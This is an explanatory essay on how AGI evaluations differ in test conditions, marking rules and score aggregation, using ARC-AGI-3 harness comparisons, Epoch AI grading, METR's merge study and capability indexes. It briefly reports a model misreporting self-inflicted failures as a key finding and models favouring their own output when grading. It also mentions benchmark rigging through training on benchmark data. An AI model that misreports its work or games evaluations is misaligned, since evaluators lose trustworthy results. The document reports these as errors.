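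The comparison works when people agree on what general intelligence is and disagree only about how much of it is enough. A machine that improves at everything gets closer to AGI by every standard in this section. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the *Nature* commentary, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. An evaluator who wants a machine to match the median adult at everyday tasks and one who wants it to outdo research institutes are looking for different abilities. If the next model is much better at mathematics but no better at judging when it might be wrong, the second evaluator may feel that it nearly meets their standard, while the first sees little progress.

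## Setting the test conditions and the marking rules

Two evaluators can agree on the tasks, the people to compare with and the level to reach, and still get very different scores from the same machine, because they can differ on what it may see, remember and use during the test, and on what earns marks. The effect of such differences is unusually easy to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, because in 2026 OpenAI and the benchmark's makers each ran one model on the same games under two sets of conditions.

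### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence. He proposed judging general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs any particular task. If two people juggle equally well, but one learned in a day and the other in a year, the quicker learner showed more intelligence by Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill that a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

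An evaluator who accepts this definition needs tasks the machine hasn't practised, and such tasks don't stay new for long. In the first two ARC benchmarks, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper on the games, argues that the leading models had probably trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the digit 3 meant green, which is correct for ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it which colours the digits stood for.

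In the games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way of selecting a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The picture changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The designers ban letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy enough to show how a game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

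### Counting moves

For each level that a machine completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. (The equation in the paper squares the 1.15 as well, but the paper's explanation and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.) Later levels count for more. If the machine completes *k* of a game's *n* levels, its score for the game is

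$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+k\cdot S_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

A machine that completes four out of five levels therefore can't score more than 10/15, however quickly it plays. The final score is the average over all the games.

The baseline comes from members of the public who tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco, usually about ten people per game. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if there is an even number of finishers. Before 14 April 2026, it used the second-best player's number, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 per cent against the old baseline of 10 and 49 per cent against the new baseline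 of 14.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best player might just have been lucky. ARC Prize also raised the maximum for a level from 1 to 1.15, because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still fall short of 100 per cent. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

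ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts. Only two of the 12 people who tried "sp80" completed it, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

When the games came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent, far below 48. But the headline comparison between "100 per cent" for humans and less than 1 per cent for machines set what a few people in ten could finish against one model's average efficiency. ARC Prize publishes the rule and its reasons, so the forum commenter momom2 is too harsh in calling this "basically p-hacking" (adjusting the analysis to get the result the makers wanted) in *momom2's Shortform*. But momom2 is right that the score hides superhuman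 play, because a machine that needs half as many actions as the baseline on every level gets 100 per cent, the same as one that only matches it.

### Two settings in July, two harnesses in September

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. ARC Prize deliberately kept its official harness simple. The harness sent the model each frame as text and asked for an action. It kept the model's replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames, but one level of a public game takes about 50 actions.

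OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff then changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The average human tester scored an estimated 48 per cent, so the model went from a little over a quarter of the human score to about four-fifths.

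OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but tailoring to the games is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI compared two runs of the same model on the same games, and the settings it changed are the ones it uses in its ordinary products. ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because anyone can tailor a harness to games they have seen. ARC Prize itself released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

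In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar comparison on 55 of the private games. In the standard harness, the model had to write down anything it would need later. In the provider's harness, it kept its private reasoning and summarised long conversations. The table gives scores and costs for four of the model's six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
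|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra's best score was therefore 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in the other. The harness also changed how much scores varied across effort settings, from 45 points to about 3. By comparison, the April change of baseline, which ARC Prize announced and explained, had moved scores by half a point.

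### Equal conditions or normal conditions

ARC Prize now publishes both results, on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the provider's harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

The argument for a shared interface is that a good harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built with three of the public games in view. In a variant of another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it, but in a further game it scored 0 per cent both times. An evaluator who credited the model with the 97.1 per cent would partly be measuring the researchers' work. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, deciding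 for itself what to write down. Astra did this rather well. It invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

OpenAI replies that a benchmark rarely measures a model in isolation. OpenAI trains its models to think privately and build on those thoughts later, so a harness that deletes those thoughts handicaps them more than it would a model trained to put everything in its replies. Testing rats with lights instead of odours has the same problem. A business deciding whether to use Astra would also be running it with a memory.

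The provider's harness also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't read the private reasoning it preserves. If each company uses its own memory system, a ranking compares whole products, and a reader can't tell whether the top-ranked product has the best model. Companies can also choose their settings after seeing a disappointing score, as OpenAI did in July.

The boundary between a model and its harness is getting harder to draw. Researchers first added chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, from outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models. If so, an evaluator who tests only "the model itself" in 2028 may be testing much of what ARC Prize excluded in 2026.

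Equal conditions make most sense for comparing one model with another. For comparing a model with people, the provider's harness seems fairer, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, although they had no notebook or computer. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then separate tools for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of a model plus its tools and doesn't compare them with its human tests.

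The format also differs, because people look at a coloured picture and the model receives a long block of text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the games depend on perception, not planning. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1 per cent on any game if it couldn't make sense of the text. That score shows that a model can read the frames with enough help, but having to read them may still make the games harder for it.

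### Moves, money and experience

A fast learner might use less time, computing power or data, or take fewer risks. *ARC-AGI-3* lists all of these and makes what it calls "the opinionated decision" to represent them by the number of actions alone. Actions are easy to compare between people and machines, and counting them penalises a program that tries everything blindly. But the rule doesn't count thinking, so a machine can consider a million possible moves before making one without lowering its score.

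At maximum effort in the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A leading model that figures out how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve.

The ranking is reversed when the measure is money. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost about twenty times as much as a successful person. ARC Prize also estimated the cost of a brain's energy at household electricity prices as 0.067 cents a game, which would make Astra some 500,000 times as expensive. The second comparison is lopsided because the model's retail price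 includes the company's chips and staff, while the brain's figure covers only electricity and leaves out the cost of raising and housing a person.

Chollet's definition is about efficiency, but whoever applies it must decide which resource the learner should use efficiently. A chemist whose experiments take a week each would reasonably care about the number of actions a system takes and not much about the computer bill. A company that answers millions of routine questions would care about the bill. Someone who shares Joscha Bach's concern with how much a system had to read first would object to both measures, because neither counts what the model had learned before the first game began.

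### What a full score shows

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent, its score in the official harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95, which matches Astra's result in the provider's harness. A reader who compares those two rows will credit the newer model with some of the improvement that came from the change of harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9 per cent.

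ARC Prize does not regard a full score on its games as proof of AGI, and says it made this clear when it launched them. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn. This position is consistent with the one the foundation took in April, when machines were doing badly and it presented its human data as "the receipt" for the statement that AGI had not arrived. If AGI means being able to learn *any* skill that a human can, then failing at one kind of learning is enough to rule a machine out, even though success at that kind would not show that it could learn the others.

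A low score counts against a machine only if the test was fair. OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness caused much of GPT-5.6's poor performance, but the model still scored below the average person with its memory restored.

### Marking by people

Grading a research plan takes judgement rather than a count of moves. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, people marked the results against lists of what they would expect from a colleague. Epoch AI's earlier *How close is AI to taking my job* used an even more personal rule and counted a task as done if the researcher who set it would want to use the result.

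In October 2026 the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call that "still a failed task", because they would have rejected or returned all of the work if an employee had submitted it. Meeting half the requirements doesn't make a piece of work half as useful, and the models may have earned their marks on the easier requirements. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart no longer communicated anything, whereas Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one.

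The newer models in the November study also fell short on every task, some by more than others. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capabilities. The graders wanted original ideas, work developed beyond a first attempt, and a sense of which findings mattered, but models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main result. So a manager at Epoch has good reason to prefer Fable, while someone who needs what the index measures has no strong reason to prefer either model.

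Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Whether that is good enough depends on whether Epoch wants to replace a member of staff or buy a single piece of work. The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects the choice of tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do is sensible if the aim is to find out what remains to automate, but the remaining collection will tend to show models failing at everything.

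Software allows a more direct comparison between marking rules, because the same code can pass an automatic test and still displease a human reader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, would merge the machine's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the marking combines hidden tests with a checklist that maintainers wrote. The marking covers whether the change works and breaks nothing else, and whether it is tidy and follows the project's conventions.

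METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an idea of how much the marking rule matters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at code changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the automatic tests of a popular coding benchmark. Maintainers would have turned down about half of them. On that estimate, an agent that scored 60 per cent under the tests would score about 30 per cent under the maintainers' rule. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, since they had no chance to read the maintainers' comments and try again, as a human programmer would.

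Some of the maintainers' requirements, such as not breaking another feature, would matter to nearly anyone. The coding conventions matter to people who will have to read and repair the code for years. Someone who wants a script to rename her holiday photographs, and will then delete it, can ignore those conventions, and the automatic tests are the better guide for her.

### Telling a choice from a mistake

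Some questionable rules are mistakes rather than expressions of a value. If evaluators with different purposes would all want to change a rule once its effect was explained to them, it is probably a mistake.

GPT-6 Astra made a clear error when Epoch asked it to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion would be unjustified whatever the purpose of the test. ARC Prize's old baseline, which could depend on one player's luck, was a smaller error of the same sort. Maintainers' inconsistency is another, since they may refuse a change that they would accept on another day, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The November study found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a further source of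 error when models do the marking.

ARC Prize squares the efficiency ratio because otherwise a machine that needed twice as many actions as a person would get half credit, which ARC Prize considers too generous. An evaluator who cares only whether the machine eventually finishes could count completed levels instead, and neither method would be wrong.

A rule that seems only to save money can be harder to classify. Testing is expensive, so ARC Prize stops a model on its official leaderboard once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow success would have earned at most 4 per cent for the level. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on one level cannot attempt the rest. A machine that needed six times the baseline on the first of five levels, and then matched people on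 the other four, would score over 93 per cent without the cut-off and zero with it. Such slow starters may be rare, but if they are common, the rule makes the test a much worse measure of learning, which would matter even to an evaluator who approves of saving money.

Whether discarding the model's reasoning after every move is a choice or a mistake depends on what the evaluator says the score means. This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The standard harness is a sound test of whether a model can keep useful notes for itself, and Astra's shorthand shows that models differ in this skill. But if the score is meant to show how fast a model learns compared with a person who forgets nothing between moves, it is too low, whatever the evaluator thinks intelligence should include.

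## Combining many scores into one verdict

After marking the tests, an evaluator usually has a separate score for each kind of task and must combine them into one verdict. Suppose two systems, A and B, take the same four tests under conditions that everyone accepts.

| System | Coding and mathematics | Office work | Physical tasks | Care and teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
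| B | 70 | 75 | 60 | 70 |

If the four fields count equally, A averages 58.75 and B averages 68.75. A software company might prefer a weight of 0.5 for coding and mathematics, 0.4 for office work and 0.05 for each of the other two fields. A then scores 47.5 + 32 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 82.5, and B scores 71.5. If everyone agrees on the marks and the threshold for general intelligence is 80, A still qualifies under the company's weights but falls more than 20 points short under equal weights.

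Suppose an evaluator divides the weight for desk work equally between its two kinds, and the remaining weight equally between the other two fields. A ranks above B if desk work gets more than 70 per cent of the weight, and reaches 80 if desk work gets about 87 per cent. An evaluator who would give desk work half the weight needn't worry about the exact figure, but one who would give it close to 70 per cent should. B can't reach 80 under any weights, because its highest score is 75 and a weighted average never exceeds the highest score in it.

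### How far a strength can offset a weakness

An ordinary average lets points in one field replace points in another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, A would gain as much from four more points in coding as from four more in physical tasks, though it is nearly perfect at the first and nearly helpless at the second. The geometric mean works by proportion. It multiplies the scores and, for four fields, takes the fourth root:

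$$\sqrt[4]{95 \times 80 \times 10 \times 50} \approx 44 \qquad \sqrt[4]{70 \times 75 \times 60 \times 70} \approx 69$$

B's scores are fairly even, so its geometric mean is almost the same as its average, but A's geometric mean is about 15 points below its average. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, penalizes uneven scores even more.

| Rule | A | B | What makes up for a weakness |
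|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 58.75 | 68.75 | A point gained anywhere offsets a point lost anywhere |
| Average, company's weights | 82.5 | 71.5 | One point in coding offsets ten in physical tasks |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 44 | 69 | Doubling one score offsets halving another, but nothing offsets a zero |
| Geometric mean, company's weights | 77 | 71 | A 7 per cent rise in coding offsets halving the physical score |
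| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 28 | 68 | Strengths do little to offset a serious weakness |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 | Nothing |

With the company's weights and a geometric mean, A still scores higher than B but no longer reaches 80. Two evaluators who agree on every weight can therefore disagree about whether A qualifies.

The right rule depends partly on whether somebody else can do what the system can't. The software company can leave the lifting to people, so A's 10 matters little to it. A system that had to run a remote research station alone could fail because of its weakest ability, so whoever sent it there would want a minimum score in every field. Driving examiners use a similar rule when they fail a candidate who parks well but ignores a red light.

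### A system that is better at everything

A third system, C, scores 96, 85, 65 and 75. It beats A by 1, 5, 55 and 25 points in the four fields, and B by 26, 10, 5 and 5. Because C leads in every field, its weighted average is higher under any positive weights, and so are its geometric and harmonic means. The software company and a nursing home may disagree about which fields matter, but both must rank C first. This kind of dominance is the main case in which a comparison holds for evaluators with different priorities.

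They can't tell from this whether C is good enough. C's average with equal weights is 80.25, just over the threshold, but its geometric mean is 79.4, just under it. If the nursing home mainly needs help with lifting, it might score C at little more than 65.

Dominance also holds only for the tasks on the list. If someone adds a test of whether a system knows when it may be wrong, and C scores 40 to B's 70, C no longer dominates B. If the other four scores share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes C overall only when the new test gets more than about 28 per cent of the weight. If the list included every computable task, no system would dominate another. Splitting a field can also end dominance. C's 75 for care and teaching might be the average of 95 for teaching and 55 for care, and if B scored 70 for each, B would be better at care.

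Measurement error can also affect the ranking. C leads A in coding by one point, and a second run of the test might reverse that. But if C scored 94 instead of 96, A would rank above C only for an evaluator who gave coding more than five-sixths of the weight, so a small error would leave most evaluators' rankings unchanged.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* scores real systems by averaging their results across ten abilities. These come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

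| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models, so the totals don't cover the best systems of 2026. They are useful for seeing how the weights affect a total.

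GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and on every narrower ability the paper scores within them, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. Some recalculations show that the totals are much less stable than this ranking.

| Weights or rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published: 10% for each ability | 27 | 57 |
| 20% each for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning; the other six share 20% | 39 | 79 |
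| 20% each for the three memory abilities; the other seven share 40% | 24 | 44 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, then nine equal weights | 28 | 61 |
| Half the weight for physical skill, with a score of zero | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0 | 0 |

The second row might suit an office that wants a well-read analyst, and the third a family that wants an assistant to remember what it heard last month. The fourth row is more surprising because it gives every ability the same weight, as the published score does, yet GPT-5 scores four points higher without being retested. The difference comes from using a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the AGI definition, that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability rather than two. Even an equally weighted score therefore depends on how the evaluator divides up the abilities.

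The weights within each ability raise the same question. Planning counts for 1 per cent of the total, as much as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. All of science counts for 2 per cent, and keeping a musical beat counts for 1 per cent.

The fifth row concerns abilities that the definition omits. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the AGI definition omits six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality, citing the importance of the body in human thought. If GPT-5 scored zero on that half, its total would fall to 28.5.

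Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. A system can't earn a high total by excelling at two or three things, and nobody has to rank hearing against arithmetic. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing the whole profile. This is a good answer to the charge that they are hiding a choice, though newspapers are more likely to print a single total, such as "57 per cent", than ten separate scores.

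*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the psychological theory from the AI researchers' use of it. Psychologists developed the theory to describe people, so they can't have shaped it to make a machine pass or fail. The AI researchers later chose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight the results and what certifies a system as AGI, and the paper argues that evaluators should disclose such choices. The theory's long history is evidence that the ten abilities are real features of human thought, but it gives no reason to weight each at 10 per cent.

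The weights don't affect the definition's final verdict, however, because its threshold is 100. If no score can exceed 100, a weighted average reaches 100 only when every score with a positive weight does, and the same is true of the geometric and harmonic means. GPT-5 therefore fails whichever mean is used, and the weights determine only how close to AGI it appears to be. An evaluator could avoid arguments about weights by also setting the threshold at 100, but very few people could meet that standard.

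### Should uneven systems score lower?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He replaces the average with a family of means that depend on a number *p*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. If *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. The 58 is the total from an earlier version of the profile.

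His reason is that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, and a complex machine can often do no more than its weakest part allows. *A Definition of AGI* also compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. This comparison fits badly with the paper's use of an ordinary average, which lets a perfect score for mathematics make up for having no memory storage.

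But if poor memory weakens a system's reasoning, its reasoning score should already be lower, and a further penalty counts the same weakness twice. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so the two seem less connected in a language model than in a person. Fourati could reply that the mathematics questions were short, and that a months-long research project would expose the missing memory. The evaluator could then add long projects to the tests and see whether the system fails at them.

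Fourati's combined score of 24 also depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of the full score. On the published 57-point profile, this gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15. Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with one hundredth of the full score instead gives 39, and raises the combined score to about 36. Nobody could measure the difference between those two levels of memory, yet it affects the result more than most disagreements about weights do.

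He points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support for the lower figure, because the puzzle designers could have lowered those percentages by choosing harder puzzles, without changing how balanced the model's abilities were.

A rule that penalises weaknesses also treats every ability on the list as essential. A deaf adult with full marks for everything except auditory processing would score 90 on the ordinary average and zero on the geometric mean. Hardly anyone would accept zero as a measure of her intelligence. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for auditory processing drops from about 60 per cent to almost nothing, because it had full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. The case for penalising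 a lack of long-term memory is much stronger than for a lack of rhythm, so the evaluator needs to justify each ability whose absence would reduce the overall score to zero.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) make nearly the opposite complaint about averages in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They say a model that does badly on any one task in a collection may have no chance of a good overall score, even if it is excellent at another. Averaging therefore favours well-rounded models and makes unfair assumptions about what users need. Both complaints can be right, because they concern different users. Someone who wants a translator has no reason to mark it down for poor chess, but someone deciding whether to call a system *generally* intelligent has reason to care about gaps, since the word refers to breadth.

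The rule for combining scores can also affect what developers work on. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean, calculated with Fourati's replacement for zero, would rise from 15 to 54. A company could raise its average by working on whichever ability was easiest to improve, but to raise its geometric mean it would have to work on memory first.

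### Two indexes of capability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, publishes an Intelligence Index with weights set by its staff. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 averages nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each of these four categories counts for 25 per cent. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, counts for 15 per cent, while AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work across business software, counts for 5 per cent. The evaluations are mainly in English and mainly text-based, and the company reports multilingual and visual ability separately.

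The category weights can change a model's score considerably. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, with an official total of 26.0. With 70 per cent of the weight on knowledge work and 10 per cent on each of the others, it would score 34.8. With 70 per cent on science instead, it would score 18.2.

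Converting results to a common scale adds another, less visible weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so 100 extra Elo points add 5 percentage points to the test score. Because the test has a published weight of 15 per cent, this adds 0.75 of a point to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that gain without changing the published weight.

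Artificial Analysis says its index may not suit every use, and it also publishes indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that the weights reflect how often a capability appears in the profession's real tasks. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35 per cent of the strategy and operations index but only 5 per cent of the law index. HLE-Diamond, a collection of difficult questions, counts for 25 per cent of the economics index and isn't included in the strategy and operations index. A lawyer and an operations manager can therefore use many of the same test results without having to agree on what intelligence is.

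How often a capability is needed doesn't always show how much it matters. In the legal index, avoiding fabrication counts for 15 per cent, so a model that invents court cases can make up the lost points with better legal knowledge and project work. A law firm might prefer to reject any model that invents more than a very small number of cases. Artificial Analysis already uses such a rule in one test, AutomationBench-AA, which gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's safety restrictions, however much of the work it completes.

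Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that took different tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

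where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from an expected 20 per cent to 80 per cent, while on WeirdML, a benchmark of equal difficulty, it needs about 35. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

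This removes one opportunity to favour a preferred model, but the procedure still gives some results more weight. A benchmark that separates models in roughly the same order as the others tends to get a steep slope and influence the index more, while one that orders them differently tends to look like noise. This makes sense for measuring what the benchmarks have in common, but is less helpful to someone who cares about an ability that the other benchmarks miss. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Somebody also has to choose the 41 benchmarks. The index can show that one model is ahead of another, but its scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, so no score marks the arrival of AGI.

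### Tests as voters

An evaluator who distrusts numerical scores might use only each AI model's rank on each test. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tests as voters and models as candidates. It calls a benchmark *cardinal* if it averages scores and *ordinal* if it combines rankings. A common ordinal method counts how often each model beats the others.

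With that method, adding a third system can change which of two others ranks higher. A beats B in coding and office work, and B beats A in the other two fields, so they tie at two wins each. If we add system D, which scores 60, 60, 30 and 60, B beats it in all four fields and A in only two, so B leads A by six wins to four. If we instead add system E, which scores 80, 77, 5 and 40, A beats it in all four fields and B in only two, so A leads B by six to four. The scores of A and B are the same in both cases, and neither D nor E could win.

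Alexander had to work around Arrow's theorem when he treated environments as voters, and the theorem also applies to ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings from several tests. Zhang and Hardt point out that a benchmark that must handle every possible pattern of rankings can satisfy Arrow's other conditions only if one test always decides the result. Ranking models by their number of wins avoids this, but then the order of two models can depend on how the tests rank a third.

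The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because an average depends on the size of each lead. Adding D or E doesn't change the averages of A and B. But averaging assumes that a point means the same on every test. Suppose an examiner marked physical tasks so severely that everyone got a fifth of their previous score. A would have 2 and B 12, and with equal weights both would average 56.75. If the examiner marked even more severely, A would come out ahead, although the order within each field would stay the same.

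Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings can change on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. For the cardinal ones, they replaced some correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a test but should preserve their order. They then searched for the combination of these changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, whose tests disagreed strongly about which models were best, the worst combination reversed the order of 54 per cent of model pairs. On GLUE, whose tests agreed much more, it reversed 11 per cent. Disagreement between tests and instability of the ranking correlated at 0.96 across the cardinal benchmarks and at 0.61 across the ordinal ones, where they added weaker models instead of changing answers.

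These results are worst cases, because the procedure could leave as little as 1 per cent of a test's answers intact, which nearly removes the test. The cardinal result therefore mainly shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. It also fits with a common factor, since weights matter less when tests agree. Adding varied tests to make a benchmark more general will usually make its ranking more sensitive to how the evaluator combines them.

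Dropping tests gives similar results. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, and tried all 70 ways of choosing four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one selection, and the 70 selections produced almost 60 different top-three rankings. In a benchmark of picture tasks, the natural images, specialist images and artificial scenes each had a different winner. The researchers conclude that benchmarks encode values about "what is salient and important". However, some of the changes must come from models with nearly equal scores, and a buyer may not care which of those comes first.

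Developers can exploit the same sensitivity through training. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training a model on a benchmark's data as manipulating the vote. A developer who knows the rule for combining the test scores can work out which tests to target.

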